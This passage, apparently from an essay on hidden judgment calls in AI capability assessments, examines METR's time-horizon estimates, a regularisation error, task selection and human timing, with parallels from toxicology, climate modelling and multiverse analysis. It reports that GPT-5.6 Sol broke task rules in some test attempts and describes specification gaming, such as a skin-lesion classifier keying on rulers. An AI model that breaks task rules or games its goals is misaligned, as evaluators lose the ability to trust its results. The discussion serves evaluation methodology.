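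When METR removed the penalty's effect, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, although their 80% horizons changed more. The penalty term is still in the code, but METR made it negligible by raising $C$ to 100,000. The error had raised the newest estimates and tended to lower the oldest, so it must have made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

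METR had not hidden any of this. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) linked to code that reproduces its figures. The current version also says that the fit of the long-term trend is not sensitive to regularisation. But that statement covers only the trend, and it was made when the best model in the paper had a horizon of 110 minutes, well inside the range of the tasks. By early 2026 the best models were near the edge of that range, where a small change of slope can move the horizon by hours. The statement was true, but anyone who applied it to each new estimate would have been misled.

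It is unclear whether the public code helped anyone find the error. METR recorded the correction in its update log and its *Progress Report* (2026), but neither document states who noticed the problem or how, and Barry's review doesn't either. The code had been public for almost a year by then, so outsiders could have found the penalty, but they would have needed a reason to look at a setting that the paper described as harmless.

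Strictly speaking, a mistake is not a value-laden choice, because it isn't an option a competent person could reasonably have picked. But it had the same effect on anyone relying on the estimates before March. A decision based on the 50% horizon would have been too strict towards recent models, and one based on the 80% horizon would have been too lenient.

### Alternatives that were not mistakes

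After the correction, Barry tested changes to the method that he considered just as reasonable as METR's choices. He fitted eleven other curves to Opus 4.6's results. Among the sensible ones, estimates of the 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting gives every model the same slope. Barry's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with almost 12 hours under METR's standard curve.

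He also repeated the analysis without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. METR keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 solved one of these tasks every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it, and on three others the success rate rose from 50% or less for Opus 4.5 to at least 86% for Opus 4.6.

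Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public solutions, which would have been an obvious explanation, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks. Barry thinks that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of problem. If he is right, leaving the tasks out would hide a real ability, but keeping them in makes the estimate depend heavily on how many such problems METR happened to include.

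The human times are another source of uncertainty. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Researchers' guesses are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of 4. These errors don't simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose recorded times are too long. A model that solves some of them therefore gets too much credit. Barry tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the data, seeing how the estimates changed, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no noise. He warns against relying on the results. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

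Some of his results for Opus 4.6 are below. The two values marked "about" follow from the percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
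| The same, with a curve that always allows a 0.5% chance of failure | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min |

Between the first row and the last, the 50% horizon falls by more than half while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Trying combinations of choices is a small version of multiverse analysis. Varying one choice at a time would have lowered the 50% horizon only to about 7 hours.

Most of the changes Barry tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizons. METR's standard method therefore leans towards false alarms for people who use the 50% horizons and towards missed dangers for people who use the 80% horizons. Nothing suggests that METR intended either bias.

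Barry nevertheless believes that the selection of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis. The best evidence comes from January, when METR (2026) moved from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. Although the models were unchanged, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. All these figures predate METR's correction of the regularisation error. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and a small part to a change of testing software. It considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges that it has no rigid criteria for choosing tasks.

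METR's confidence intervals capture part of this uncertainty. Its code produces them by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and attempts from the existing suite, and they often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But resampling cannot add kinds of tasks that the suite lacks. In a separate study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. In Schroeder's terms, the choice of curve is user-assessable, because anybody with METR's data can try another one. The decision to test mostly software is closer to a fixed value, because a reader who prefers other tasks has to build them, time people on them and run the models again.

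### Disputes over the human times

Many people treat METR's graph of rising time horizons as a guide to how fast AI is advancing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks they can learn almost nothing from it. He points out that the tasks are much tidier than real work, and that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He mainly criticizes the measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that it had about three successful attempts per task. It paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for success and another for the fastest person on each task, so most may have earned more by taking longer.

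METR had not commented when Witkin's article appeared, although its publications address most of his points. It agrees that its estimates of how long tasks take humans are probably too long. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

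Which comparison is right depends on the question. The maintainers' times are the right ones for judging whether a model could replace a company's senior engineers, and they give a much shorter horizon. An outsider attacking a system they have never seen lacks a maintainer's knowledge, so the contractors may be the better comparison for that threat. METR's choice is defensible for some purposes, but readers can't see it in a graph labelled with the time tasks take "humans".

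Witkin is also right that the confidence intervals leave out errors in the human completion times. METR usually answers that the trend matters more than the level. If every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be so uniform, because expertise may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones.

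As a rough calculation, suppose METR's times are correct for one-minute tasks but five times too long for ten-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Models that appeared to progress from one minute to ten hours would have reached only two hours. That is 6.9 doublings rather than 9.2, so a doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine. The difference is large enough to change a forecast, but growth would still be exponential. The METR author who wrote the January note makes a similar argument. Because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, he expects even an error that grows with length to have little effect on the long-run doubling time. He is less sure about the apparent acceleration in 2025 because, as a colleague pointed out to him, it depends on the longest tasks, most of which have no measured human time.

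An independent analysis supports METR's trend but not its estimates for individual models. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) refitted METR's data with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not increase as tasks get longer. The doubling time was about 130 days, compared with 121 under METR's type of curve. But GPT-5's 50% horizon was 1.8 hours, about half the figure METR had published in January. The new curves also predicted held-out results slightly better. Gulyas could do this only because METR had released its data, but he used the same tasks and human times, so he could not test Witkin's objections to them.

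Witkin also worries that models have seen some of the answers in training. He used METR's public files to identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original suite and found that 11 of them consist of tasks with public solutions. Barry's private-only analysis partly addresses this concern, since most estimates barely moved. It may not fully address it, because he and Witkin may define a public solution differently.

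Witkin concludes that nobody can fix the graph and that people should look for better information elsewhere. That seems too strong for the long-run trend, which has survived several changes of method. On single models, he and METR are much closer than the tone of his article suggests. METR had reported 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note discusses this estimate, and its author says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, goes further in the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk. She considers statistical noise a tiny fraction of the real uncertainty, most of which concerns how far test results carry over outside the tests.

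### Scoring attempts that broke the rules

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that some of its attempts had broken the rules of the tasks. The rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR reported what three ways of scoring those attempts would do to the 50% horizon:

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
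|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

This scoring decision alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while all of Barry's adjustments to the Opus 4.6 estimate together changed that estimate by a factor of about 2.3.

Each treatment makes a different error more likely. An attempt that breaks the rules may pass without showing that the model can do the work, so counting it as a success risks a false alarm. Counting it as a failure risks missing a danger, because the model might have completed the task within the rules. Discarding the attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than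 five years of full-time work.

The result also depends on how many violations METR caught, since it would have counted any it missed as ordinary successes. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so a different set-up might have produced fewer violations and made the scoring decision much less important.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

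METR disclosed the scoring choice and its effect on the estimate about as well as anyone could, and the choice did not settle the verdict. METR was sensible not to rely on such an unstable figure. But a reader who wants to challenge the verdict now has to examine the other evidence, and METR's summary, which OpenAI had to approve under a confidentiality agreement, does not identify the other benchmarks or include the model's scores on them. The trend is public, but it is weak evidence on this point. Most new models do land near it, but anyone who relied on it alone would also have cleared a model that had jumped far ahead.

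## Why assessors miss some of their own choices

METR could show how three scoring rules affected GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because it knew it had to choose a rule. But for almost a year it had overlooked how much its regularisation setting mattered, even though the code was public. Douglas (2018), in *From Tapestry to Loom*, asks whether scientists are aware enough of their own judgments to make all of them transparent. They probably are not, given that METR missed one of its own.

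Even when nobody is hiding anything, assessors can miss a choice because it came with a standard method, other people made it long ago, it rests on knowledge the assessors can't put into words, or its effect only became clear later.

### Choices that come with the method

Johnson explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that any finite body of evidence fits more than one hypothesis, so anyone who generalises from it has to add assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply. These range from the belief that the future will resemble the past to the constraints that engineers build into a machine-learning program. People usually learn such assumptions as part of learning their job. A toxicologist who extrapolates from rats to humans is following her training and may not feel that she has decided anything.

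A good technical reason can make an inherited choice even harder to notice. Machine learning textbooks give theoretical and methodological reasons for choosing one algorithm over another. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg takes these reasons seriously, but he also thinks that applying them inevitably involves judgments about other things people value. An engineer who already has a sound reason to use the standard method has little cause to look for those judgments.

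Sterkenburg discusses Johnson's example of a sleeping drug whose clinical trials used the male metabolism as the standard. The trials did not account for differences in how women process the drug, so women took doses that were too high. Treating all patients alike is simple, and scientists generally regard simplicity as a virtue, so the researchers could have taken this approach without thinking they were choosing whose safety to protect.

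Chemical regulators have tried to make such assumptions explicit. They use the word "default" for an assumption that assessors use when they lack data, such as the assumption that a chemical that causes tumours in rats may also cause them in humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency has written down many of its defaults. In the 2009 report *Science and Decisions*, a committee of the US National Research Council pointed out that the agency also relied on unstated ones, which the committee called implicit or "missing" defaults. One was that people at the same stage of life are equally susceptible to many carcinogens. Another concerned chemicals that nobody had studied adequately. Because assessors had no estimate of the risk from these chemicals, the chemicals carried little or no weight in decisions, much as if studies had found them harmless. The committee recommended that the agency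 replace its missing defaults with explicit ones.

Suppose a factory uses a solvent that causes cancer in 10 out of every million people exposed to it, then switches to a substitute that nobody has tested. If the assessment has no risk figure for the substitute and counts it as zero, the risk appears to vanish. But if untested solvents of this type cause cancer in 30 people per million on average, the switch triples the expected risk. Nobody needs to have judged the substitute safe, because leaving its entry in a table blank has the same effect. Counting untested chemicals as harmless also discourages testing, since a test can only make a manufacturer's product look worse.

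AI developers handle some untested or poorly tested abilities more cautiously than this. Anthropic's explicit default is to assume CB-1 capabilities when in doubt. Its comparisons with earlier models also cover untested abilities to some extent, since a model that is no more capable overall is probably no more dangerous in those respects. Toxicologists reason similarly when they estimate an untested chemical's toxicity from that of structurally similar chemicals.

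But both methods start from hazards somebody has already listed. If a developer has no threat model for a hazard, it has no reason to run a test or set a threshold, and the hazard doesn't affect the verdict. A reader who sees a low rating can't tell whether the developer considered the hazard and dismissed it or never thought of it. Comparison with an older model doesn't help if nobody tested that model for the hazard either. So AI assessments do have a version of the missing default, mostly for hazards the developer hasn't listed.

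An unstated default can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR's main time horizons are for software work, and METR found far shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight. Readers who apply the main horizons to other kinds of work are assuming that models do equally well there.

### Choices spread over many people and years

Assessors will find a missing default only if somebody thinks to ask about the blank entry. Some philosophers think asking would no longer help in climate modelling, because nobody could now reconstruct what effects the choices had.

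They are responding to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who suggested in 1956 that scientists could leave value judgments to others by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is. Politicians or citizens would then decide whether that probability was high enough to act on. An obvious difficulty is that scientists have to choose methods before they can calculate any probability, and different methods favour different errors.

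Sometimes they can correct for this. Suppose a toxicologist can use either of two stains to detect diseased tissue in rats. The first flags 95% of diseased samples but also 20% of healthy ones, while the second flags 80% and 5%. Let $a$ be the share of diseased samples that a stain flags, $b$ the share of healthy samples it flags by mistake, and $f$ the share of all samples it flags. The true share of diseased samples is

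$$d = \frac{f-b}{a-b}$$

If 30% of the samples are diseased, the first stain should flag 42.5% of them and the second 27.5%. Putting either result into the formula gives 30%. The toxicologist may have chosen the first stain because she particularly wanted to avoid missing disease, but that preference no longer affects her estimate, apart from random variation.

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2009 that social values influence estimates of uncertainty in climate modelling, and Winsberg developed the argument in 2012. The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reconstructs his version in four steps:

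1. Scientists calculate the probabilities of future changes from the spread of projections that existing climate models produce.
2. That spread depends on choices the modellers made over the years, such as which physical process to add next and how to represent it.
3. The evidence often did not settle those choices, and social values filled the gap.
4. Scientists cannot correct for the effects of the choices, as the toxicologist corrected for her stain.

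Social values therefore influence the probabilities, whatever the scientists who calculate them intend. Winsberg describes two ways this can happen. A modeller may prefer an option because it makes the less harmful error more likely. Modellers may also prioritise some predictions over others. They care more about surface temperature and drought than about the average height at which air pressure falls to 200 millibars, and those priorities affect which parts of a model they improve.

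The fourth step matters most for disclosure. One American climate model from the mid-2000s had over a thousand parameter options and more than a million lines of code, written by more than 100 people. Its parts exchange data throughout a simulation, so nobody can assess each part separately and add up the errors. Earlier choices also limit later ones, because a new way of representing clouds may only work with the existing treatment of the atmosphere. The toxicologist needed two error rates to correct her result, but correcting a climate model's result would require knowing how each of thousands of choices affected it, given all the others. Winsberg therefore thinks that values lie in the "nooks and crannies" of the models, where nobody can now identify them.

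Parker accepts that evidence often fails to settle modelling choices but doubts that social values usually settle them instead. Modellers may add a process because they already have the code for it, because it is easy to fit into the existing model, or because they are experts on it. Once a leading group has added a process for reasons of convenience, other groups may add it because everybody now expects a modern model to include it.

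She is probably right about many of the motives. Her objection matters to anyone who wants to disclose them, because modellers who answer honestly will often say they used the code they had. But Winsberg claims that most of the choices could only be defended by saying which predictions or errors matter more. He does not claim to know why individual modellers made them. A choice made for convenience can still make a model worse at predicting drought than flooding, and people who live in dry places will suffer the consequences. Pragmatic motives also make choices harder to find, because a modeller who uses whatever code is available has little reason to record the alternatives.

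Parker also objects that current knowledge of the climate can't justify an exact probability such as 0.38. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, often uses broad categories instead, such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. In its 2007 report, the IPCC judged it likely that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the model projections for a given emissions scenario. For an average of 3°C, that means 1.8°C to 4.8°C. This range was often wider than the 90% probability ranges in individual studies, partly because the experts allowed for known weaknesses in those studies. Parker argues that scientists may be able to justify such a broad statement even if they can't say how each past choice affected the models.

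Broad probability categories hide the effect of some modelling choices but not others, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the models project average warming of 3°C, and scientists treat the projections as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The probability of more than 4°C of warming is then about 2.3%. If past modellers had made other reasonable choices, the average might have been 3.2°C, and the probability would be about 5.5%. That is more than double, but both probabilities count as "very unlikely", the IPCC's term for anything up to 10%. With an average of 3.4°C, the probability would be about 11.5%, which is only "unlikely".

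A small influence therefore won't change which broad category an estimate falls into unless the estimate is close to a boundary. This matters for AI, where a verdict that a model is above or below a threshold uses only two categories. Even a verdict this coarse can depend on earlier choices if the model is borderline. It would help to adopt the other part of the IPCC's practice, in which experts widen the range to allow for weaknesses they know about but can't measure exactly.

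Widening the range is itself a value-laden choice. A narrow range is more useful if it is right but more likely to be wrong, so someone has to decide whether its usefulness or the risk of error matters more. Parker acknowledges that this older argument fits climate science well, though she does not commit to it. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* goes further and argues that such choices keep climate modelling value-laden despite the recent criticisms. It still describes Jeffrey's proposal as achievable where methods add little uncertainty about the uncertainty estimate and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result.

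For disclosure, though, the broad range is an improvement. A known group of people chooses it at a known time and can explain why they made it so wide, which they can't do for a line of code from decades ago. With a broad range, the older choices still affect the result, but it depends less on them and more on a choice that somebody can defend.

Parker notes that researchers sometimes publish estimates they would not fully accept as their own. A 2009 report on the UK's climate projections said that, as a general guideline, users could use the distribution between the 10% and 90% levels, but it acknowledged elsewhere that the figures left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker suspects that researchers publish such estimates partly because the methods are available and give numbers in a familiar form, while broader expert judgments may seem less rigorous.

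AI assessments have not yet reached this stage. Barry could refit METR's results under several other assumptions, but no one person could do that for every choice in a climate model. Anthropic's biology verdicts also build on one another, but only a few months separate Mythos 5 from Opus 5.5, and each model has its own system card. The problem will get worse if developers keep basing new verdicts on old ones while their staff leave and they retire the old models.

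### Judgments that experts cannot fully explain

An expert working alone on a single judgment can also fail to say what it rests on. A virologist who reads a laboratory plan may sense that it will fail before she can say why. She has seen many experiments go wrong, and some of what she learned from them is tacit, meaning she can use it but can't fully express it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in "Transparency Is Surveillance" that asking experts for their reasons can make things worse. He builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency encourages deception. Public transparency requires experts to justify themselves to people without their training, but many of their reasons make sense only to someone who has that training or shares the experience of a particular community. Experts under pressure to justify themselves can invent reasons that outsiders will accept,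 or restrict themselves to judgments that outsiders can follow.

Suppose the virologist is grading plans written with an AI model, and the developer asks her for reasons a government official could check. She gives a plan a low mark because the timing feels wrong, but she writes that step 4 lacks a source. Step 4 does lack a source, but that isn't why she marked the plan down, so a reader would learn the wrong lesson about what the model can't do. After a few rounds, she might start marking down only plans that lack sources. Her stated reasons would then be honest, but her grades would be worse, and a dangerous model could pass as harmless if it made subtle mistakes in its citations and none in the laboratory work.

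The second outcome is easy to overlook because it looks like successful disclosure. Metzen worries that publicity can lead experts to give reasons other than their real ones, and Nguyen adds that it can change the judgments themselves. He still thinks societies need transparency, which exposes bias and corruption, but they also need trust and can only reach a painful compromise between the two.

His argument does not show that unexplained judgments are reliable, either. The virologist's feeling about the timing could come from long experience or from a dislike of unfamiliar methods, and she may not know which. But outsiders can learn something about a judgment without hearing the reasons for it. For instance, the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed, so readers can see that the choice of experts mattered, even if none of the chemists could fully explain their rating. A long record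 of correct predictions would be better evidence of reliability, but nobody has one for novel chemical weapons.

Tacit knowledge also creates a problem for disclosures that cover only values. *Beyond values* (Majszak, 2025) argues that scientists bring other personal resources to uncertain decisions. They use values to settle what is desirable, as when a climate scientist decides to study heatwaves because heatwaves kill people. They use tacit knowledge when they are uncertain about what is possible, and intuition when they are uncertain about the actual state of the world. A scientist who relied on intuition could truthfully say that no value influenced her, even though another competent scientist might have judged differently, with different consequences for the people who rely on the result.

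### Effects that nobody foresaw

Asking designers about their motives works better for some choices than for others, as three cases from machine learning show.

When a company wants software to identify good job applicants, the designers have to decide what "good" means, because the software needs something measurable to predict. They could ask managers to rate old applications for teamwork, but the ratings may be unreliable or biased. Sales figures are easier to measure, but they capture only part of what the company wants. Turning a vague goal into a precise task in this way is called problem formulation. If the designers explain their goal and why they chose sales figures, readers can see that the software may undervalue people who are good at working with others. The designers may not have thought of this choice as a value judgment, but a few questions would reveal that it is one.

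We learn less about inductive risk from assessors' motives. One system was built to find patients who needed extra care, and its designers measured need by past spending on healthcare, perhaps because spending data were plentiful. Black patients tended to have less money to spend on care than other equally ill patients, so the system underestimated their needs. If one of two equally ill patients spends \$10,000 a year and the other spends \$6,000, a program that predicts both sums perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy, and its measured error will be zero. The designers could disclose how they weighed false alarms against missed patients, or compare error rates between groups, without exposing the problem, because those checks also use spending as the measure of need. Finding it requires separate data on how ill the patients are.

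Designers' motives reveal almost nothing about specification gaming, in which a system meets its formal goal in a way its designers did not want. One program for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant lesions in its training photographs were more likely to appear next to a ruler. Its designers could describe their aim of recognising cancer, and every decision they made in pursuing it, without mentioning rulers.

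Designers struggle to anticipate such shortcuts because the features a system relies on often don't correspond neatly to any human concept, according to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). In psychiatry, for example, a specialist can pick out features of a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, and explain why they matter. If designers instead let the system construct its own features, they can report that they did so, but they may be unable to say what those features are or whether a psychiatrist would accept them.

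Studying the system's effects is more promising, since a program that relies on rulers will do badly on photographs without them. This is the prospective form of value transparency, and it can also fail. The hiring software might end up applying one plausible idea of a good employee at the expense of another without making an obvious mistake, so nobody would have a failure to investigate.

Tests of AI models have the same problem. METR's method of scoring attempts that break the rules has little effect on the estimate for a model that seldom breaks them, but it largely determined the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if METR had fully explained its motives for the standard scoring rule before it tested that model, readers would not have known how much the rule would matter.

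### Unnoticed and unrecoverable choices

Some of these choices are only unnoticed, and someone with enough time and the right records could find them and work out their effects. Others are unrecoverable because the information needed to disclose them no longer exists or nobody can express it. Unnoticed choices limit what assessors disclose in practice, but only unrecoverable ones limit what they could disclose in principle.

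When assessors fail to disclose a default, it is usually just because they haven't noticed it. The National Research Council's committee found several defaults by asking what regulators did when they had no data. Even a choice that a whole field has overlooked for years can still be identified. In *Prediction and Uncertainty*, Shepherd and Sobel discuss ethical choices implicit in the current approach to climate prediction. They criticise the approach for taking a global view that fails to bring meaning to local experience, but the choices can be identified whether or not one accepts that criticism.

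Choices may also be recoverable when people cannot see into the process that contains them. Ratti cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person, given their nature, cannot know everything relevant about it. A program that is opaque to its designer today may be less opaque to a team with better tools next year.

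If a climate modeller picked a method for representing clouds 30 years ago and left no notes, the motive may be lost for good. Scientists may still be able to find the effect of that choice by changing the method and running the model again. They already run models with different parameter values to see how the projections change. But choices interact, and checking every combination of just ten choices with two options each would take 1,024 runs. At three weeks per run, a single computer would need about 59 years. Faster computers would reduce that time.

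More computing power would not recover the model that scientists would have built from different early choices, because they adapted later parts of the model to earlier ones. Replacing an early part while keeping the rest produces a combination that nobody would have designed. Scientists would have to repeat decades of work to find out what the alternative would have looked like. Douglas makes a similar point about research on depression. Drug patents encourage researchers to study treatments that companies can patent, and nobody knows what they would have found by now without that incentive. Redirecting the research would show only what they can find from now on.

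Winsberg's argument is therefore strongest against retrospective disclosure, which depends on motives, and against any claim to know a model's full alternative history. It is weaker against prospective disclosure, which only requires knowing how relying on the model would affect things people value. Winsberg himself has not treated the problem as hopeless, and *Scientific Models and Decision Making* (Winsberg and Harvard 2024) calls for strategies to manage value judgments in models.

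Tacit judgments are also partly recoverable. An interviewer may draw out some of the virologist's reasons, and a second virologist can grade the same plans, but the first may never be able to put some of her reasons into words. A developer can't disclose on the day of release effects that will only emerge in use, but it can update the disclosure later if it keeps looking for them.

Most choices in a recent AI assessment should still be recoverable, because the people who made them can usually be asked and the code and test results probably still exist. Developers would lose much of that advantage if they waited as long as climate modellers did to look for these choices.

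## Methods for finding hidden choices

The simplest way to look for recoverable choices is to have a group of people write down every assumption they can find. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen described a structured form of this review in 2011. The group works through the reasoning behind an assessment, lists the assumptions, and scores how much values could have influenced each one. The scores show which assumptions most need a justification.

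Suppose five people review a developer's claim that its model can't help attackers. They score each assumption from 0 (values could hardly have affected it) to 4 (values could easily have settled it). The assumption that attackers write in English gets 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4. The two reviewers who gave it a 4 noticed that testing only in English saves the developer money, while potential victims bear the risk if the model helps attackers more in another language. The average score of 1.8 makes the assumption look harmless, so a group that discusses its disagreements will learn more than one that only averages its scores.

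Such a review requires few resources, and it can cover choices that would be hard to vary in an experiment, such as the decision to study one hazard and not another. But a group can only list assumptions that at least one member notices, which is a reason to include people from outside the field. The scores are also only opinions about how easily values could have affected a choice, and they don't measure how much the choice affected the result.

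### Several teams with the same data

Researchers can see how analysts' choices affect results by giving several teams the same data and the same question. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used methods of their own choosing to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, which means that one team estimated slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players than for light-skinned players, while another estimated odds almost three times as high.

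Wherever two competent teams used different methods, there was a choice, even if neither team noticed it. A single team could have described its method perfectly without readers learning that another sensible method would have given a different answer. Asking the teams about their values would not have helped much either. Bertran and colleagues note that analysts' stated beliefs about the hypothesis were not strongly associated with their results.

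Results in other fields are also unstable. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which independent analysts reanalysed 100 published findings from the social sciences, each at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect.

In a larger study by Breznau and colleagues, published in 2022, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about immigration policy and again reached widely varying estimates. The organisers then reviewed the teams' work and classified the choices in it. According to Balaji and colleagues, the elements the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

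The classified choices explain only 2.6% of the variance in results, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make an assessment transparent by listing its choices. If the results had a standard deviation of 10 units, a reader who knew all the classified choices could predict a team's result with a typical error of about 9.9 units, since $10\sqrt{1-0.026}\approx 9.9$, compared with 10 units for a reader who knew nothing about the team's methods.

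The teams' choices could still have mattered despite this figure. The teams all had the same data, so the differences must have come from something they did, whether by choice or by mistake. The organisers may have overlooked some choices or put different ones in the same category. The effect of each choice may also have depended on the others. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Saltelli and colleagues, who traced most of the variation to such interactions. If so, even a complete list of choices would be a poor guide to the result unless readers also knew how the choices interacted.

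These studies can take years to organise. They also don't test choices that the organisers make for every team. For example, all 29 teams in the football study worked with the same records of players' skin tone, so comparing the teams cannot show how a different way of rating skin tone would have affected the results.

### Running every combination

A single team can imitate many teams by running a multiverse analysis. The analysts list the choices in a study, decide which options are reasonable for each, run the study with every combination of those options, and compare the results.

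*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) reanalysed an earlier study that Cassee had co-written. That study covered 685 open-source projects that had adopted continuous integration, a practice in which software automatically tests each proposed change to a program. The researchers concluded that after adoption, developers needed less discussion to review changes but made about as many changes during a review. They had fitted one trend to the time before adoption and another to the time after, and looked for a jump or a change of slope. This required decisions such as how to divide up time, how much data to ignore around the switch, and how to average the data. Cassee and Feldt picked nine decisions and ran the analysis with all 3,072 combinations of the options they considered.

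Only 6 of the 3,072 variants matched the original on all four outcomes. In about a third, at least one of the original claims lost its support. In another third, at least one result conflicted with the original, and in the rest the software could not fit at least one of the models.

The number 6 overstates the study's fragility. To count as a match, a variant had to agree with the original on the significance and direction of three quantities for each of the four outcomes. If each of those twelve had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, only about 7% of variants would match completely. Cassee and Feldt also counted a result as opposite if it was significant and the original was not. The results for the two measures of discussion were more robust. About 20% of variants matched the original on each, and few gave opposite results.

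Only six variants reproduced all of the original results, and all of them divide time into 45-day periods, while the original study used 30-day periods. This suggests that something outside the nine decisions had also changed.

A multiverse also shows which choices matter. When Cassee and Feldt changed only the length of the periods, the overall outcome changed in 86.3% of cases. Yet none of the 14 software engineering studies they found that used this technique gave a reason for its period length. Changing the number of digits to which the software rounded the data changed the outcome in only about 2% of cases, but rounding is usually a default setting, and a group listing value-laden assumptions would be unlikely to think of it.

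Cassee and Feldt propose that researchers grade their reasons for each choice on a scale. The lowest grade is for choices that researchers made without noticing. The higher grades are, in ascending order, for choices based on convention, a general rule of thumb, the properties of the data, and a causal theory of the subject. An assessor could publish the grade next to each choice, so that readers who see "we used the default" would know where to look. Even a high grade doesn't determine which error the assessor should risk.

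A multiverse analysis covers only the choices that its analysts include. Cassee and Feldt left out the selection of projects, partly because they could not repeat the data collection. METR's comparison of curve fits similarly kept the same tasks throughout. Analysts also have to judge which options are reasonable. Including poor options can make a sound result look fragile, and leaving out good ones can hide how much a result depends on the analysts' choices.

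### Ranking choices by influence

Few readers would know what to do with 3,072 results, so a useful disclosure has to pick out the choices that matter most. Analysts often fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices and treat the coefficients as measures of influence. Rewolinski and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. They propose a method called DECIDE, which works on the results directly:

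1. Take one choice and sort the results into groups that agree on every other choice.
2. Measure how much the results differ within each group.
3. Combine these differences into one score, for example by averaging them.

If the analyst measures differences by their variance and then averages, the score for choice $i$ is

$$I_i = \operatorname{mean}_{b}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{j}\, f(j,b)\big]$$

Here $f(j,b)$ is the result with option $j$ for that choice and combination $b$ of all the others.

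In one example, a program's accuracy depends on three yes-or-no choices. Switching either of the first two always changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. Two results that are 5 points apart have a variance of 6.25, and two that are 4 points apart have a variance of 4, so DECIDE ranks the first two choices above the third. A simple regression gives the first two no influence because the rises and falls cancel out.

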